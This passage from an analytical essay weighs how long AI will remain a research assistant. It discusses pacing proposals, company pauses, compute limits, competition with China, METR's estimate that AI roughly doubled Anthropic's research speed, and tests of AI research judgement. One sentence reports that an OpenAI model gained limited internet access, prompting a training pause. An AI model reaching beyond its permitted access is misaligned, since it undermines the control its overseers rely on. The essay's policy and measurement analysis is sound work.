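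Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He now believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Much of that time would fall within the research-assistant period.

### How much slower, and for how long

Amodei calls his proposal "pacing" and says it does not mean halting training. Outside evaluators would first work inside the companies, then democratic countries would agree to limit the speed of progress, and finally the United States would seek agreements with countries such as China. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that he considers a ban on using AI to make biological weapons the easiest global agreement to reach, with shared tests before release harder and a speed limit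 on AI that improves itself harder still. Of these three, only the speed limit would directly lengthen the research-assistant period.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed writing such a speed limit into US law. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

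Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would want companies to resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China.

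Other policy researchers want to prepare for a slowdown without yet committing to one. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of US AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the government to help develop the tools for pacing. Fist and Khan's think tank, the Institute for Progress (IFP), would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and how much of each is too much. If a company passed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources elsewhere. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could limit how much AI capabilities rise within a given period.

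The case for deciding early is that companies and governments may lose the ability to choose later. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that the window for oversight is shrinking, although no company has disclosed an AI system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

### What companies have done

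OpenAI has slowed down the most visibly. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller-scale training continued. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited access to the internet.

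These pauses slowed capabilities as well as releases, but not by much. Together the two lasted less than four weeks, and some research continued during the first. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Parrack also suggests that a steadier pace might not have slowed OpenAI overall if it had prevented these setbacks. If so, pacing of this kind wouldn't lengthen the period.

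The cancelled release was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned for October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. GPT-6.1 already existed when OpenAI cancelled its release, so the decision delayed customers' access more than it delayed research. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

Under OpenAI's stricter requirements, a model now has to pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work and another before the public can use it. The first review can slow progress in capabilities, because employees use new models to do research, while the second mostly slows release. OpenAI's extra monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, which leaves a little less for everything else.

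Most of the other commitments don't slow anything yet. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's first essay. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let in outside evaluators, who could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down but would not slow it themselves. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic's most direct step is an experimental 14-day version of the waiting period, which does slow capabilities.

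### What the proposals would add

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of several measures. The first three rows of the table come from Lifland, and the last comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Start one initial training run six weeks late, while other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
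| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to a SAR, 4 weeks to TED-AI |
| Wait 60–90 days | About 2 months to a SAR, 3.5–5 months to TED-AI |
| Limit capabilities research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

The waiting period delays a SAR by roughly the length of the wait. The delay to TED-AI is longer, presumably because each delayed model also delays its successors. For these estimates, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid some of the delay by improving its AI in small steps.

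The limit on computing power has a larger effect because it cuts both experiments and AI labour. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, so a 15% limit would reduce that share by a factor of about 4.3. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times faster, so speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. On that basis, the limit would roughly halve the speed of progress.

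Halving the speed has the same effect as doubling the distance. In the earlier example, with four years of progress left and an acceleration factor that starts at 2 and doubles every year, the period would last 23 months instead of 15. Larsen and Dean estimate a somewhat longer delay, but for a different event.

Suppose instead that companies hold the factor at 2 for the whole period. Compared with letting it double every year, the number of years this adds for a distance of G is

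G/2 − log₂(1 + (G ln 2)/2)

With G = 4, this is 2 − 1.25, or about nine months. It is three months with G = 2 and just over two years with G = 8. A speed limit therefore adds the most time when AI is still far from matching the best researchers. Some people expect a SAR in 2027. If they are right because the distance is short, holding the factor at 2 now would add little time, and a longer period would require something closer to a pause.

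Holding the factor at 2 would also get harder over time. Without the limit, it would be 4 after a year and 8 after two. Under the square-root relation, after one year companies would have to cut the computing power for capabilities research to a quarter of what they would otherwise use, and after two years to a sixteenth. For the company in the example, the share would fall from 64% of its computing power to 16% and then 4%, so any fixed percentage would be too strict at first and too loose later.

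### Why the period may look longer from outside

Delaying a release is different from slowing research, though people often call both "slowing down AI". Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for delaying only the release, just as drug companies can develop dangerous compounds in the lab but must test them before selling them. This could protect the public from unsafe products, but it would do little to lengthen the research-assistant period, because the company could keep using its new model to build the next one.

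It would, however, change what outsiders see. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months. If that delay stayed the same, outsiders would see the period start and end equally late, and its length would look right. But if the delay grew from two months at the start of the period to eight months at the end, the period would look six months longer to the public than it was inside the company.

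A delay of the same length also hides more progress as research speeds up. At twice the historical pace, a six-month delay hides a year of ordinary progress, and at four times the pace it hides two years. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a company did this with its first SAR, the public might go on seeing useful assistants long after the company had stopped needing human researchers.

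Keeping models internal might even shorten the period slightly, because a company that serves fewer customers has more chips for research. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 19% of its computing power to serve customers. If it moved all of that to capabilities research, the square-root relation implies that progress would be about 14% faster. But in practice the company would keep selling its older models, and losing customers would leave it less money for new chips.

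This makes the release dates of public models a poor guide to when the period ends. Sarma and colleagues note that AI companies don't systematically report how much of their research AI does or how much computing power it uses. Chan and colleagues want governments to require such reports, and to consider having independent evaluators test AI systems before companies use them internally.

### Rivals who don't slow down

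A company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. This is why Amodei wants governments involved. Some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

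Slowing down in one country raises the same problem with China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. If Chinese companies kept their present speed, the nine-month delay in the example above would be more than enough for them to catch up.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese AI companies wouldn't keep up their speed if American progress slowed, because they learn from American models. They train on the models' answers, copy methods that have already worked and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. A slowdown would leave less to copy, so the American lead would shrink by less than the slowdown. Parrack adds that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China and could speed up again if it needed to.

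These arguments suggest that American companies could slow down modestly without losing their lead over China, but they are weaker for a long slowdown. China can't overtake American models by copying them, but it could through its own research, given several years. Anthropic also says early evidence indicates that its new protections have cut the data others extract from its models by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, China will fall further behind, but its progress will also depend less on American companies, so an American slowdown will slow it less.

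An agreement between the two countries would avoid much of this problem if each could tell whether the other was complying. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two rival states that first choose how closely to oversee their own AI industries, then repeatedly decide whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove that it is complying. Punishment also deters less as AGI gets closer. If it takes six months to catch a cheater and AGI is three months away, the cheater has little to fear. An agreement to lengthen the period is therefore easier to keep if countries make it while AGI still seems far off.

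Within a country, Larsen and Dean propose that companies record every job on their chips, classify each as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Classifying the jobs would be the hardest part. For example, a method that makes models cheaper to run helps safety researchers but also speeds up capabilities research. Larsen and Dean count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, which closes one loophole but could restrict useful safety work.

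### Political objections and the cost of delay

Neither government welcomed the idea in September. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Since then the White House has called for steps similar to Amodei's outside evaluators and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures would make a slowdown easier to verify, but they don't commit anyone to slowing down.

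Slowing down also delays whatever good the more capable AI would have done. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If better AI would lead to a cure, delaying it by a year could mean another year of deaths. But a company that does less capabilities research can use the chips to give more people access to existing AI. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. This would spread present benefits faster, but it would not provide a cure that only a more capable model could find.

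Chan and colleagues raise a different cost: a badly designed law might let a government slow every company except one it favours.

### Chips that build up during a pause

A pause may also delay progress less than it seems. If companies stop capabilities research but keep buying chips, they will have many more chips when they start again, and research will go faster than before.

The earlier formula for research effort gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose four years of progress remain, research effort has been tripling every year, and companies pause for one year:

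| What grows during the pause | Research effort when work resumes | Delay to the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same as before | 12 months |
| Only the supply of chips, by 3.3 times | 1.8 times as much | 5–6 months |
| Everything that goes into research | 3 times as much | About a week |

The strange result in the last row follows from the assumption that effort triples every year. Most of the research in a four-year period then happens near the end, so skipping the first year loses very little. This is an extreme case, because idle researchers would not learn how to use three times the resources. But even in the middle row, companies recover more than half of the lost time.

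A limit set as a percentage has a similar weakness. If a company's total computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, then after about 15 months, 15% of it will equal 64% of the starting total.

One way to prevent the build-up is to stop making the chips. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of a research group that studied the idea, proposes a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Governments would then phase out the older chips. The plan relies on a very concentrated supply chain, in which one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more.

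How long a pause could last depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. The group says that training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be hard to hide. But if better algorithms kept halving the computing power needed every eight months, as Lermen estimates they do now, a training run that needs 300,000 chips today would need about nine in ten years. If each halving took two years instead, the run would still need more than 9,000. To last a decade, a pause would therefore have to slow research on algorithms as well as the production of chips.

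## How much AI assistance already speeds up AI research

Whether or not companies slow down, the length of the period depends on how fast AI research is moving now. Estimates of the acceleration factor at one company in October 2026 range from 1.1 to 2.9, even though this should be the easiest disputed point to settle, because the work has already happened. If four years of progress remain at the historical pace and the factor stays constant, the period would last more than three and a half years at a factor of 1.1 and about 17 months at 2.9.

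The estimates come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary that thezvi quotes, they saw internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, counts of code, and figures on training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the company's acceleration met often with METR's staff and did some of the analysis.

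On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that AI progress had clearly accelerated, though its staff still disagreed about parts of it. They had not expected to find much acceleration. They reasoned that because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing computing power, a clear acceleration would probably require remarkable growth in something else.

### The index behind the estimate

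METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that the loop-strength calculation used earlier. The index treats benchmarks like exam questions of different difficulty. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is

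score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. Fitting this curve to all the scores at once puts every model on a single scale, even models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. This is necessary for comparisons over long periods, because a benchmark that was useful in 2024 may be far too easy now. On Epoch AI's public version, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4.

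METR found the acceleration by comparing how many points Anthropic's models gained per year before and after October 2025. The comparison assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If points at the top represent smaller advances than points at the bottom, the pace could appear to double when it had not.

The curve also becomes less reliable as models approach full marks. Going from 50% to 52% on a benchmark takes very little extra ability, while going from 97% to 99% takes about 14 times as much. A small error in a high score therefore becomes a large error in measured ability, in either direction. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete task-based tests had already begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). Public models have the same problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are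 improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Twice the earlier pace, give or take

On Anthropic's index, progress since October 2025 has run at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The company made about two years of historical progress in one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the results of other ways of analysing the benchmarks:

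| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range over other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most METR staff on the project | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The 95% interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within one method. The choice of method matters at least as much. A factor of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

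Including other companies' models probably lowers the figure because it raises the baseline. METR suspects that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If the earlier rate had been 36% higher, the same recent progress would give a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.9. Some of the doubling may therefore reflect Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

The result also depends on unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one large jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise the old rate of progress. The difference matters for forecasts because a faster rate would continue, unlike a one-off jump. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR estimated a higher acceleration than the 1.7 in Anthropic's earlier system card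 for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer unreleased models. Each new model that stays above the old trend makes a one-off jump less likely, but three models are a small sample.

Progress on benchmarks had already sped up once before, for a different reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's measurements of time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40% that October. Both came at about the time companies put more effort into reinforcement learning and introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nearly all of METR's baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025, falls after the April 2024 speedup, so the recent doubling is on top of a pace already fast for the industry as a whole. The earlier episode also means that an acceleration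 of this size can come from a new training method, without AI doing much of the research.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Its staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but people find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them.

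METR's factor compares Anthropic's rate of progress with its own past rate, so it also includes speedup from causes other than AI. If the factor is 2 and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, the company would progress at 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution. AI then makes progress about 1.7 times faster (2/1.2), which matches the figure in the AI Futures Project's November update. The table applies the same calculation to other estimates, assuming AI's share is always 80%.

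| Total acceleration | Pace without AI's contribution | Factor due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.02 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.9 | 1.38 | 2.1 |

These factors slightly understate AI's total contribution, because engineers already had some help from AI during the baseline period.

AI still mostly assists researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

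METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration within 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, computing power for training and experiments, and data, and found none that were significant. This finding is directly relevant to the argument that the period will be long, which relies heavily on a shortage of chips for experiments. But METR has little confidence in the finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

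### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can see the benchmark estimate, but not most of what persuaded METR's staff that AI was the cause or that no bottleneck was near. Some of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and the researchers who saw it were unsure how to combine it.

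McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the public is left to trust a judgement without being able to examine the argument behind it. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

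METR's staff also could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, the interviews did not cover especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused to provide data in a few cases.

A more basic limit is the kind of task the index covers. Benchmarks mostly consist of well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, which are also the easiest tasks for companies to train AI on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise warns that the 2024 acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to verify, which includes much of what researchers still do themselves. Anthropic could be getting twice as good each year at solving the problems it is given while improving much more slowly at choosing which problems to work on.

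The 1.9 figure could be too low. METR reports in a summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that several growth rates have risen further in recent months. If the pace was still rising in October, the factor for that month alone may have been higher than the average since the previous October. Gains on the index have also sometimes understated the growth in what models can do in practice.

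### What Anthropic had said before

Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose during 2026 but lagged behind its private ones. In April, the company said that AI was "well short" of causing a sustained doubling in its pace of progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering, not research judgement. Its August risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

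The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3.

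METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and said that Anthropic appeared to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

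Whether a company has reached a twofold speedup depends partly on which comparison it uses. In April, Anthropic referred to a doubling caused by AI. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for a speedup of about 1.7 times. That is below 2, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true figure could just as well be above it.

METR had found more serious faults in an earlier report. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence did not establish it. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation and ignored the possibility of AI greatly speeding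 up research well before then. METR found roughly this kind of speedup in its own assessment nine months later.

### Why staff say 12 and the company gets 2

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures than the company's progress would suggest. In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, people using its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Staff reported much smaller gains from earlier models, and the increase has come since Claude Opus 4.6:

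| Model in use | Uplift that staff reported |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2, mean over 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Median 2, mean about 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 |
| Most capable internal model, October 2026 | About 12 |

The surveys are not fully comparable. The Opus 4.5 figures discussed in *Wunan's Shortform* come from people who used the model heavily. Only 16 people answered for Opus 4.6, and their estimates ranged from 1.3 to 8, according to a comment under *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort. Still, careless answers alone probably don't fully explain a rise in the average from about 2.5 to 12.

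Part of the gap comes from work that AI does not speed up. In a hypothetical 40-hour week, for example, AI might make a researcher's coding 12 times faster and analysis 3 times faster, while other tasks take just as long as before.

| Work | Hours without AI | Speedup | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | 20 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Analysing results | 8 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Meetings, decisions and waiting for experiments | 12 | 1 | 12 |
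| Total | 40 | About 2.4 | 16.3 |

The researcher does the same work in 16.3 hours, making them about 2.4 times as productive. If coding took no time, they would be only 2.7 times as productive. Nearly three quarters of the remaining hours go to tasks that AI has not changed.

This explains the gap only if staff answered for the tasks they give to AI. A 12-fold productivity gain across the whole job would already account for meetings and waiting. Under the strict test in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the earlier figure of 4 would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, at everything from coding to meetings, without AI. The post calls this very unlikely. A figure of 12 would require 12 hours of work in each hour.

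Computing power accounts for more of the gap. Under Greenblatt's rough rule from earlier, with chips held constant, a true uplift of 12 would make the company's progress only about 3.9 times faster. Using the same rule in reverse, Kwa calculates that doubling the pace would need an uplift of about 3.5, and making it 1.7 times faster would need about 2.6. So even after allowing for chips, staff seem to be overstating their uplift by a factor of between three and five.

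The benefit of better assistants may also take time to appear in the index. Models that finished training in September came from months of earlier work, much of it done with weaker assistants. If the newest model does help far more than its predecessors, most of that benefit has yet to show up. In that case, the 2 should rise towards the 12 as Anthropic's progress speeds up further in 2027, whereas sceptics would expect the gap to persist.

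### When more output is worth less

AI also leads people to do work they would otherwise have skipped. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws a project's dependencies and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. AI may speed up such jobs more than 20-fold, but Kwa supposes that they are worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary work.

Suppose a researcher completes 12 tasks in the time one used to take. If one is as valuable as before and the other 11 are each worth a tenth as much, the total value is 1 + 11 × 0.1, or 2.1 times the old level. The researcher could accurately report a twelvefold increase in output, although the research advanced only about twice as fast. If the 11 tasks were each worth 5% as much, the total would be about 1.6 times the old level, and at 20% it would be 3.2 times.

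Counts of code have the same weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, which Anthropic itself calls almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Kwa estimates uplift from the eightfold figure with a standard economic formula:

U = M^b

Uplift can be estimated as U = M^b, where M is the factor by which code output has increased and b is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and b = 0.5, uplift is about 2.8. This estimate hardly changes if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes than the formula assumes, so the main uncertainty is whether the new code is as useful as the old.

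AI often writes longer code to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as long for the same function, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with the most important code, and estimates an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

However, longer code cannot explain most of the recent growth. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and then to 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, and Kwa doubts that the newer models are much wordier. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, made in July, is close to the 2.6 implied by METR's later finding. The two estimates use largely different data, so their agreement is more convincing than another survey would be, but both rely on guesses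 about how labour and chips combine.

### Trials with developers

METR distrusts self-reports because of that 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The trial is good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps. It is a poor guide to how useful AI is today, because the developers used models from early 2025 and some had little experience with AI tools, whereas Anthropic's staff now use much better models every day. A misjudgement of the same size would not explain the Slack polls. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4, and dividing the polls' figure of 12 by 1.4 still gives more than 8.

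METR began a larger trial, with about 40 developers according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). By then AI had become useful enough to interfere with the experiment, because developers did not want to work without it and had some choice over which tasks to include. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer holds back the tasks where AI helps, the trial will find no effect. This selection biases the result towards zero, and the bias grows as AI improves.

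In February 2026, METR (2026) proposed several ways around this. People might agree to give up AI for shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay. Researchers could also study records of how people use AI, such as the code developers post on the software-sharing site GitHub, where Claude Code wrote about 4% of the contributions. None of these fully replaces a randomised trial, because people who use AI more also differ in other ways.

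Later that year METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who estimated their uplift at between 1.4 and 2 times. The survey was far larger than Anthropic's polls and accounted for low-value tasks by asking separately about speed and value, but respondents could still have overestimated their uplift. They were a wide range of engineers and researchers, most without access to a leading company's unreleased models, so one would expect lower figures than at Anthropic.

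Estimates from people who follow AI companies closely were also modest. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speedup in research engineering at about 1.4 times in January, rising to 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic by the spring. At about the same time, Todd thought in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers had become more productive but that progress had probably not sped up much. Under Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 1.6 gives a factor of only about 1.3. A rise from 1.3 in the spring to 1.7 in October would be fast, but the spring estimates may have been too low.

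### What each view takes from the evidence

People who expect a short period can cite an outside estimate that AI has sped up research at a leading company by more than most observers expected, with no obvious obstacle ahead. Several forecasters brought their dates forward because of it. They can also cite the trend in self-reports. Even if every figure is several times too high, uplift would still be growing about as fast as staff say it is, provided the exaggeration is constant. But it may not be constant, since people can create more low-value work as AI gets cheaper and faster.

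Those who expect a long period can accept METR's estimate and dispute what follows from it. Their stronger argument is probably the distinction between set tasks and open-ended ones, because nothing in METR's public evidence shows that AI has doubled the pace at which models improve at choosing research directions. Someone who thinks models would need ten more years at the historical pace to gain that ability would still expect the period to last another five or six years if the factor stayed at 1.7 or 2. They can also argue from the earlier formula for the feedback loop, by which a factor of 1.7 requires a strength of only about 0.4, well short of the 1 at which the loop sustains itself. But that formula gives the speed after the loop has had its full effect, and today's 1.7 may be an early point on a rising curve.

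The difficulty of measuring the speed of AI research is a practical obstacle for people who want to choose how long this period lasts. McCandlish says the assessment shows why outside evaluators are useful, and it revealed an acceleration that Anthropic's public report had understated. But a speed limit needs an agreed measure as well as access for evaluators. If a law capped the acceleration factor at 1.5, Anthropic would exceed the cap on its own index but not once the analysis included other companies' models.

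## Whether AI systems can take over research judgement

How long AI remains a research assistant depends on how far it still has to go, as well as on its current speed. AI already writes most of the code at leading companies, so what it still lacks is probably mostly research judgement, or research taste, which is skill at choosing problems, designing informative experiments and knowing when to change course. People who expect a short research-assistant period think AI will soon acquire this skill or will hardly need it, while those who expect a long one think AI is still far from having it.

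### Why judgement is harder to train than coding

*TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, describes taste as what guides researchers through decisions with no obvious right answer. Suppose a team tries a new training method on a small model and sees no improvement. The method may be useless, the model may be too small to show the benefit, or the team may have set up the test wrong. The team has to decide whether to drop the idea, repeat the test, or use a month's worth of computing time on a larger test.

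Coding is much easier to teach than research judgement. A company can have a model write a program, then test the program and reward the model if the tests pass, all within minutes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) points out that easy checking also helps while the AI is working. The AI can write its own tests, see what fails and keep fixing it, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. Redwood Research thinks this helps more than the easier training does.

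The results of a research decision may take weeks to arrive, and nobody learns what the rejected alternatives would have shown. Companies could instead train AI on expert opinions, but experts often disagree.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After pairs of researchers discussed their differences, agreement rose to 68%, counting only the judgements they were strongly confident in.

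If one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability p, two researchers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% then implies that each researcher is right about 62% of the time, and 68% implies about 80%. Discussion can therefore make expert opinion much more useful for training, but the scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time and produced a final test of only 92 comparisons.

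On that test, experienced researchers would be expected to score 77%. Claude Fable 5 scored 48%, rising to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and the other 18 models did no better than chance. Models tended to favour whichever proposal most directly answered the question that had prompted it, even though their instructions warned against this. Only one model scored above chance, which is too few to establish a trend and a reason to be careful with the AI Futures Project's method of extending recent gains in research judgement in a straight line.

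*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, and experts can be wrong. A model with better judgement than theirs might even score badly.

Judgement may also depend on experience in a particular field. *You can't skip exploration* argues that people develop taste by exploring, and that taste in one field doesn't automatically carry over to another. If so, AI might need to run many experiments of its own before it became good at choosing them. But it could also learn from a company's records of past experiments, and thousands of copies could share what they learned.

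### What agents did with open-ended questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI can run a whole research project. The researchers gave agents the main questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Those papers' authors then graded the results as they would grade submissions to a leading conference. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

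One question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credits for using the model, further credits for chips, and internet access.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. The agents did the engineering well, fixing faults in their computing environment and running hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own.

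The agents mostly failed by giving up good ideas after weak tests. The first agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The second tried six approaches, most of them on artificial data, and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left, but instead of starting again it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

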